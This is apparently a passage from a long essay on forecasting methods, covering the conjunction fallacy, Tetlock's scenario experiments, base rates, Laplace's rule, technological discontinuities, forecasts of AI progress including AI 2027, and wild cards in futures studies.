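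### What imagining does to experts

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence or arguments for it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the outcome. In a later experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students imagined catching an invented disease. Those who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

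In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported an experiment closer to real scenario planning. Consultants had recommended scenarios as a cure for overconfidence because they make clients imagine how they might be wrong. Tetlock had experts work through different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. As the economist Bryan Caplan recounts on Econlib, the probabilities the experts gave beforehand added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average.

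Tetlock's explanation was that a vague idea, the break-up of Canada, had turned into a series of vivid events: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. He wrote that each picture makes it "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, gives the fullest summary of the results. Stories about change inflated people's probability estimates more than stories in which things stayed the same, and adding detail inflated them further. Specialists were more susceptible than well-informed people judging outside their own field. Experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, were more susceptible than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. This was surprising because foxes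 were the better forecasters in the rest of his research. In this case, hedgehogs were protected by their dismissal of the odd scenarios.

Caplan writes that the exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because people raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, which seems the safer reading. Canada stayed together, but Quebec rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had raised the odds of a break-up was hardly foolish. The total of 158 per cent is much stronger evidence. Exactly one of a complete set of separate outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, whatever Canada did.

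Imagining alternative histories can also distort experts' judgements of probability. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics to imagine how history might have gone differently. The more effort the experts put into these alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them. But according to LeCompte, the exercise also partly corrected the tendency to remember old forecasts as better than they were.

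### Did people misunderstand the question?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that many people who seem to commit the conjunction fallacy have simply understood the question differently from the person who asked it. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean believable or well supported by the evidence. A psychologist who describes Linda at length also implies that the description matters, which it wouldn't if the question were purely about logic.

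In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 committed the conjunction fallacy. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had committed the fallacy gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is small, but the result fits the objection that people may not read "probability" in its mathematical sense.

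Some of the other experiments are harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman offered people $25 if a sequence of their choice came up when they rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. The instructions didn't mention probability, yet 65 per cent of the 125 people who played for real money chose the longer sequence, apparently because it had a larger share of green.

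Doctors ranking a patient's likely symptoms made the same error in 91 per cent of cases on average. Sixty of the 62 who answered a follow-up question confirmed that they had read each symptom as one among possibly several, which makes their ranking a mistake.

The wording objection probably explains much of the Linda result and less of the one from Istanbul, where professional forecasters chose from a scale of percentages. It also applies to conversations about scenarios. Someone who calls AI 2027 "quite probable" may mean only that the story is coherent, and the danger is that this person or a listener will then treat the remark as an estimate of the odds.

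### When a story should change a reader's mind

A better defence of the forecasters in Istanbul is that the story may have alerted them to a possible cause. Someone who heard only about a break in relations had to think of reasons for one, and Poland might not have come to mind. Perhaps 0.47 per cent was about right and 0.14 per cent was too low. The experiment can't settle this, because the rule shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. Neither event happened in 1983, but both chances were so small that this doesn't show which estimate was more accurate.

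A good scenario can draw attention to possibilities that people overlook. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". Some saw a version that left out several major causes, such as a flat battery. They should have judged "all other problems" much more likely as a result, but they raised its probability only slightly, and experienced mechanics did little better.

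Johnson argues in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* that policymakers who extrapolate present trends will miss ways in which new technology could start a nuclear war, and that "imaginative yet realistic" stories can challenge their assumptions. But learning of a new path to war feels much the same to the reader as being carried away by a story.

*Burdensome Details*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends remembering that every added detail makes a scenario less probable. If a futurist describes an arms race that begins when China refuses to sign a treaty, the reader should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. Yudkowsky also suggests thinking of other reasons for the same outcome. The Istanbul question was about a break in relations for any reason, and someone who had listed several reasons would have been less likely to rate the break as less probable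 than a single story. One commenter replied that futurists usually mean "something like this will happen", but admitted that some readers will still take the fictional details as the claim.

Writers have a good reason to include details, because a precise statement tells people more. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to prove right. Kokotajlo and colleagues kept their account of 2027 concrete throughout for much the same reason. Readers can accept this trade-off as long as they remember that the extra detail makes a forecast less probable.

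### Remedies that experimenters tested

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then varied the questions.

| How they asked | Share who gave the higher figure to the combination |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
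| As percentages, after first estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Asking "how many" out of a hundred men, instead of "how probable", reduces errors on this kind of problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because picturing individual men makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable".

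Training in statistics also helped, but mostly when people could see both statements. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error only 36 per cent of the time in the most transparent version of the Linda problem. When different people judged each statement, advanced training made no difference. Knowing about the fallacy is therefore of limited help to scenario readers, because they normally see a story without a second statement to compare it with.

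A reader can make the comparison by judging how likely the ending is before reading the story, and then judging each major step separately. Frequencies are harder to apply, because a forecaster can ask in how many of a hundred worlds like that of 1982 the Soviet Union invades Poland, but can't count those worlds like men in a survey. The question may still remind the forecaster that the worlds with both an invasion and a break in diplomatic relations are only some of the worlds with a break.

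Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent removes the contradiction, but it may leave the distortion in place. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70 per cent chance of staying together and a 30 per cent chance of breaking up. After working through the scenarios, the expert raises these to 78 and 80 per cent, which add up to 158. Scaling them down in proportion gives about 49 and 51, so a break-up has gone from unlikely to slightly more likely than not without any new evidence. When Tetlock pointed out the foxes' errors, they did something like this and shifted towards the relative odds they had formed during the exercise. The hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts.

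Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose keeping the scenarios and adding separate judgements of how likely they are. *Integrated strategic forecasting* describes a method for this that the RAND Forecasting Initiative developed with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Subject experts and forecasters both take part, and one worked example covers how AI will change now that AI agents run as desktop products. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, because someone who has spent weeks on a story is badly placed to judge how likely it is. But the story can also influence forecasters who read it first, and in a later tournament, training in probability helped forecasters more than training in scenarios.

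### Reading Kahn and AI 2027

A reader might put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 10 per cent, then read a vivid story about each of Kahn's four ways for a war to begin and judge them at 5, 4, 4 and 3 per cent. If a war can begin in only one of these ways, the reader's estimates now add up to a 16 per cent chance of war.

The reader then has to ask where the extra six points came from. Someone who had never noticed that unprotected bombers give both sides a reason to shoot first has learned about a real danger and should probably raise the estimate. The 50,000 dead in Kahn's story about the base near Mobile should not raise it, because the size of a disaster gives no information about how likely the explosion was.

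A set of scenarios, such as Kahn and Wiener's eight variations or the Centre for Future Generations' five futures, may be no safer than a single story. When Tetlock's experts considered several futures, they came to see all of them as more likely. Neither Kahn and Wiener's set nor the Centre's gives probabilities, so nothing prompts readers to notice when their own estimates add up to more than 100%.

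The two endings of AI 2027 can seem to cover every possibility. Superintelligence arrives by April 2028 in both, so a reader comparing them can easily forget the futures in which it comes much later or never. In April 2025 Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, had a median estimate of 2031 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so by his estimate more than half of the probability lay outside the scenario.

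The Istanbul experiment would be easy to adapt to AI. One group would judge the chance that AI systems kill most people by the end of 2030. The other would judge the chance that a company automates AI research and keeps using a system its safety team distrusts, and that AI systems then kill most people by the end of 2030. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that the second group would often give the higher probability, especially if its members hadn't thought of that sequence of events before.

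People who already have firm views about AI may be much harder to persuade. Josh Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100 to spend weeks examining one another's arguments. At the end, the worried group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, both close to where they had started. The comparison is loose because the study tested the effect of arguments rather than stories.

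Writing a story doesn't always pull its author towards it either, since Kokotajlo's median date moved later while he was working on AI 2027.

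## Using base rates when a technology has no precedent

A reader who distrusts a persuasive story can start by counting past events. In September 2011 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly the share of past four-month periods that had included such an event.

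That 20 per cent is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The earlier four-month periods are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the rate. The forecasters lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly, and then on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. An event with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five, so the killing doesn't show that their starting estimate was wrong.

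### Eleven quiet years

Kahn had almost no data from which to estimate the chance of nuclear war. A nuclear exchange had been possible only since August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and none had taken place by 1960. The base rate was therefore zero, which no strategist would have accepted as the chance of a war.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can estimate the chance of an event without precedent. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of the event, and assumes that, before any evidence, every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the event has happened in s out of n years, its chance in the next year is (s + 1) / (n + 2). After eleven years without the event, that chance is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent.

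The same rule covers longer periods. The chance that the first year stays quiet is 12/13. If it does, the chance for the second year is 13/14, and so on up to 51/52 in the fortieth year. Multiplying these fractions gives a chance of 12/52, or 23 per cent, that all forty years stay quiet. Laplace's rule therefore gave a 77 per cent chance of at least one nuclear exchange by 2000. By 2026, after 77 quiet years, the chance of an exchange had fallen to 1/79, or 1.3 per cent, for the next year and to 34 per cent for the next forty years.

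The figures for 1960 look precise, but they depend heavily on choices that someone could reasonably have made differently.

| What a forecaster counts in 1960 | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges since the first Soviet bomb (none in 11 years) | 7.7% | 77% |
| The same, with a starting assumption that favours very small and very large risks | 4.2% | 53% |
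| Years since 1945 in which anyone used a nuclear weapon in war (1 in 16) | 11% | 91% |
| Outbreaks of world war since 1901 (2 in 60 years) | 4.8% | 78% |

Eleven quiet years are also consistent with a very wide range of risks. They would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of happening if the risk of war were 24 per cent a year, and would have been almost certain if it were one in a thousand. Over the next forty years, the higher risk makes a war practically inevitable, while the lower one gives it a 4 per cent chance. Seventy-seven quiet years narrow the range considerably, since the same one-in-twenty test excludes risks above about 4 per cent a year. But the test doesn't exclude the annual risk of one in fifty that came up at Kahn's Tufts lecture, which would leave a 21 per cent chance of 77 quiet years.

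Laplace's rule leaves out most of what a strategist knows. It counts 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as just another year without a nuclear war. It also assumes the same risk whether bombers stand unprotected on their runways or missiles sit in silos. Kahn had shown that this difference was crucial with his story about the fear of surprise attack. With so few years of data, describing how a war might start was at least as useful as counting the years without one.

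### Training people to use reference classes

Most questions about world politics have better precedents, and base rates do seem to help with those. In the first year of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

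The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters and period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
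| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, forecasters trained in probability did best, followed by those trained in scenarios and then those with no training. The gains were modest, but they lasted for months after a course shorter than a school lesson. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2 per cent of forecasters in elite teams. These "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last, far better than anyone else.

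The experiment can't show how much the reference classes contributed, because probability training included several other lessons. It also didn't test the effect of reading a vivid story. Scenario training even included a warning against giving separate outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made about Canada.

A bigger limitation is that the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, while Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012, and forecasters could compare that with the fate of many other governments. Even on short questions, a base rate can mislead. On the question about the China seas, trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 against 1.31,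 because the trained teams had given a deadly clash lower odds.

### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Evidence about longer periods is scarce because researchers have to collect forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them could be checked in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change.

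A base rate depends on the choice of reference class. In one set of questions about nuclear proliferation, about 12 per cent ended in a change over 25 years, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons. The questions covered only countries that might plausibly build a bomb. Including all of the world's roughly 200 countries would have lowered the rate to about 1.5 per cent. Both rates are correct, but only the first is much use for judging the risk from a plausible candidate such as Pakistan.

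The researchers compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every case the base rate for the period, calculated from outcomes that no forecaster could have known. The researchers' Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures below are doubled to match the tournament's scale.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
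| Specialists in the subject | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Other forecasters | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| The base rate for every case | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| No change | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The forecasters beat a base rate calculated from what later happened, which suggests that knowledge of particular cases can add much to a base rate. Specialists gave the countries that did go nuclear an average chance of 72 per cent, while other forecasters gave them 52 per cent. Specialists did no better than the others on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that this is because the science of building a bomb is better understood than the causes of secession. The evidence is thin, though, because only 47 people took part, they spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

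In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. We can compare their estimate with the one we get by applying Laplace's rule to the 52 years without such use since Nagasaki.

| Years ahead from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 16% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 32% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | 49% |
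| 100 | 40% | 42% | 65% |

The specialists' figures are consistent with each other, since a 5 per cent risk in each decade compounds to 40 per cent over a century. The others gave 13 per cent for the first decade, which at a constant risk would compound to 75 per cent over a century, but they estimated only 42 per cent. People often underestimate how quickly a small risk accumulates.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists, who had given the lowest odds, got the best scores. That is weak evidence that they judged the danger correctly. If the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, there would still have been a 28 per cent chance that nobody would use one in that period. Tetlock and colleagues point out that one run of history can't show whether people were lucky or the risk was tiny. They recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises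 forecasters very heavily for giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

### AI results that skilled forecasters thought unlikely

Forecasters made that kind of mistake about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate the largest risks to humanity. They also answered shorter-term questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to advances that AI went on to make.

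| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same progress in language models lay behind all four failures, so they aren't independent. Still, superforecasters, who had the best records in ordinary forecasting, gave the lowest odds each time. They had earned their reputation on questions where things usually change slowly, and a habit of expecting slow change may have hurt them here, although the odds alone aren't enough to establish how they reasoned.

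The same people expected too much of climate technology. In 2024 machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. So always expecting faster progress wouldn't fix forecasters' errors. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individuals, but it did not beat extending the trend.

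A trend is also a kind of precedent, drawn from the technology's own recent past instead of from other technologies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed how useful trends were to 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were readers of the AI Digest newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

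| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% (later 72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
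| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on the first two tests, but forecasts about the world outside the tests were less reliable. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it rose nearly fivefold after an out-of-date starting figure was corrected. They also overestimated how much AI would worry the public.

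In a year of forecasts about AI test scores, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This suggests that such accuracy can't settle when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion about its own tournament, where accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

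### How often do technologies jump?

Forecasters worried about a break in a trend can also count how often past trends broke. Researchers including Daniel Kokotajlo did this for 38 trends at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The trends ranged from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new design reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and "robust" if it clearly broke with a well-defined trend.

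Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. The average chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 big jumps in 50 technologies and guessed that only about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share of technologies with a jump to 8 per cent.

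Counting jumps per unit of progress instead of per year gives a much higher figure. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. A forecaster can therefore start from 1 per cent when asking whether a jump will come in the next ten years, or from 14 per cent when asking whether a given advance will come as a jump. Evidence that is twenty times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't should raise the first estimate to about 17 per cent and the second to about 77. AI has been advancing so quickly that a count per year may understate the chance of a jump, but nobody has shown that the count per unit of progress is right either.

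Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. It found no jump of even ten years in the two AI trends it studied, the ratings of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition. The image-recognition trend covered only two years of competitions before AlexNet, the program many people regard as a breakthrough, so there was little earlier data to compare AlexNet with.

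Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the shape of the trend one expects. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects steady growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the accelerating curve that warships had been following. People may disagree about whether AI will jump partly because they disagree about which curve it is already on.

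The jump AI 2027 describes is, at least at first, smaller than its dramatic tone implies. By the end of September 2027, its fictional company has made nine years' worth of progress in methods. Even if that progress had come all at once, it would fall just short of the ten-year minimum for AI Impacts to count it. If the company's research then stayed at fifty times the normal speed, it would be ten years ahead of the old trend in October 2027 and a hundred years ahead in the summer of 2029. The low base rate for hundred-year jumps is therefore the wrong one for judging the arrival of AI that can do research. Clear jumps of at least ten years were more common, appearing in 16 of the 38 trends.

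Some jumps might have been predictable from trends in other technologies. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, could carry a weapon across the Atlantic many times faster than any aircraft, about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. But rockets had been improving faster than aircraft for some time. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had enough range. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

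The main argument of AI 2027 has a similar form, with the automation of AI research as the threshold. Precedent gives this idea some support. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI has such a threshold, and Grace's finding doesn't show that it does.

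### Three anchors for AI

People who forecast the effects of AI usually start from one of three kinds of precedent, and their predictions differ enormously.

| Anchor | Who relies on it | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run economic growth | Most economists | US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year |
| Past technologies such as electricity | Many economists; people who expect AI to spread slowly | Large changes over several decades |
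| AI's own recent trends | The AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The clearest evidence about the first anchor comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent annual growth, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2 per cent. The economists gave a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but most expected the economy to stay close to its historical path. Their reasons included base rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

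They also considered a world in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, they predicted growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by mid-century, which would double the economy every twenty years. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which assumes a deliberate slowdown, the economy doubles roughly every year.

Long-run growth is a less reliable base rate than it appears, because it depends on the period chosen as the reference class. American growth has been remarkably steady for about 150 years, but for most of the centuries before 1800 the world economy grew by well under 1 per cent a year. Someone who looks only at the last century will expect similar growth to continue, even though the pace of growth has changed dramatically at least once in the last two thousand years.

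Comparisons with past technologies allow for more upheaval, but suggest that it takes time. Electricity changed factories only after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors, decades after the first power stations opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked people to rank AI against earlier inventions. The experts' most popular answer, to which they gave a 35 per cent chance by 2040, was a "technology of the century" on a par with electricity. They gave another 35 per cent chance to something bigger, such as a change on the scale of agriculture.

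The same experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, their median date for it is 2050. These figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the often-quoted median makes the experts sound more confident than they are. The survey can't show how much comparisons with electricity influenced that date.

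AI's own trends give much earlier dates, but they also require a choice of reference class. By METR's measure, the best AI system in April 2026 could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent reliability. If that task length doubled every seven months, the older pace, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every four months, the more recent pace, it would reach about 6.4 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

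The faster trend was clearly the better guide to that test. A trend in test scores is a much less certain basis for forecasting the whole economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Forecasters can therefore rely on AI's recent trends to predict what machines will be able to do, and on economic history to predict how quickly businesses will use them.

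That combination makes sense as long as people remain necessary for research, investment and the reorganisation of firms. If AI could do that work too, the slow spread of electricity would be a poor precedent, because people had to do all the work of adopting electricity. In some economic models, automating both production and research makes growth accelerate. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give such explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, provided that AI can broadly replace human labour.

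## Wild cards: how scenarios handle surprises

A forecaster who relies on economic history or recent AI trends can fail to anticipate a war, a crash or a revolution that appears in neither. Futurists call such an event a wild card if people consider it unlikely and it would change the whole situation if it happened. *Surprising Scenarios* (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018) traces the term's use in futures studies to 1992, when the French firm BIPE Conseil, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and the American Institute for the Future introduced it, mainly for business planning. The futurist John Petersen later extended it to other subjects.

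Whether an event counts as a wild card depends on who is judging. Hauptman and Steinmüller point out that a technological breakthrough may astonish most people but not the experts who foresaw it or the people who planned it. They also distinguish wild cards, which planners can list in advance, from "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for events that nobody had thought of beforehand. Silva (2013) surveyed the literature in *Wild Cards* and found that specialists disagree about whether a wild card has to be improbable. One of them, Oliver Markley, has a separate category for likely, important events that few people find credible.

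### Why a future without surprises is unlikely

Suppose a planner lists twenty wild cards, none of which affects the others, and gives each a 5 per cent chance of happening during the forecast period. The chance that none happens is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 64 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. A baseline that leaves out all twenty will probably be wrong, even though each one is unlikely.

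| Number of wild cards | At least one, if each has a 2% chance | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| 40 | 55% | 87% | 99% |

The result depends on the events being independent. If a war makes a depression and a famine more likely, surprises will come in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them. In the extreme case, where all twenty happen together or not at all, there is a 95 per cent chance of no surprise and a 5 per cent chance of twenty. The average is one wild card whether the events are independent or fully linked, but the planner would need to prepare very differently.

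### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Planners may also underestimate the chance of a wild card. In 1962 the economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, wrote the foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's study of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. He warned of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency seems strange to planners because they have never considered it seriously. They take its strangeness as a sign that it is unlikely, so they never do the examination that might have shown it to be likely.

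The American army in Hawaii expected sabotage, a danger it knew, so it parked its aircraft close together where guards could watch them. This made the aircraft easy targets from the air.

Schelling argued that planners should judge strangeness and probability separately, not that strange events are usually likely. Markley makes the same distinction with a category for events that are likely but hard to believe. A familiar danger can also get too much attention. After Pearl Harbor, surprise attack was the danger American strategists knew best, which may help explain why so many of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with one.

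Hauptman and Steinmüller quote two scenario consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, who think organisations tend to deny that strategic surprises can happen. They recommend imaginative scenarios of unlikely events, written well enough to be believed. Such scenarios may overcome denial, but they can also make people overestimate how likely the events are, as happened with Tetlock's experts on Canada.

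### What Kahn and Wiener left out

In their 1967 article in *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener list about ten groups of shocks that could cause major changes in the "old" nations, roughly those that had existed since the First World War, but leave them all out of the surprise-free projection. The groups include wars, revolutions, pestilence, economic stagnation, cheap doomsday machines and stronger international organisations. If each group had an independent 10 per cent chance of occurring in 33 years, the chance of at least one would be 65 per cent.

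Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* observed that social and political changes are much harder to forecast than technological ones. The end of the Soviet Union is the clearest example. Kahn and Wiener projected that it would have 350 million people and an early postindustrial economy in 2000, and they assumed that the old nations' frontiers would hardly change. By 2000 the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia no longer existed, and Yugoslavia had broken up. Two of the eight canonical variations include a weaker Communist movement, but that does not imply that the Soviet Union would split into fifteen countries. The list of excluded shocks included "civil strife and revolution", but that phrase is broad enough to cover almost any upheaval. Kahn and Wiener's article also projected that Pakistan would become an intermediate power with 230 million people, but its eastern half broke away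 as Bangladesh four years later.

The oil shocks are a more complicated case. Kahn and Wiener considered the worry that natural resources would run out and rejected it, although Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?*, by a blogger who had read part of their book, describes the book as older than such worries. The two expected advanced economies to depend less on cheap or convenient raw materials, and did not expect desperate shortages. In the long run they were partly right, as rich countries came to use much less oil per dollar of output. But the price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974. Their article assumed that trade would move freely except during a war or great crisis. Arab exporters began their embargo during a war, so the exception technically applied, but the article gave readers no idea how much an interruption could hurt.

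Rejeski and Olson write in *Has Futurism Failed?* that Shell's scenario exercises made the company face a possible disruption in Middle Eastern supplies, and that it diversified its sources before the oil embargo. But an oil company had good reason to think about oil supplies, so this success doesn't show that the same method would have warned Shell about a surprise outside its business.

The buildup of carbon dioxide in the air was already known in 1967. The oceanographer Roger Revelle told a meeting of the commission for which Kahn and Wiener wrote their article that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1900, which proved almost exactly right. He thought this might warm the world by a few tenths of a degree or by three or four degrees. Kahn and Wiener listed the growing output of carbon dioxide as one of a hundred innovations. They also expected new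 techniques for preserving the environment, but none of their lists includes a political movement to demand them. In April 1970 an estimated 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and by the end of that year the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency.

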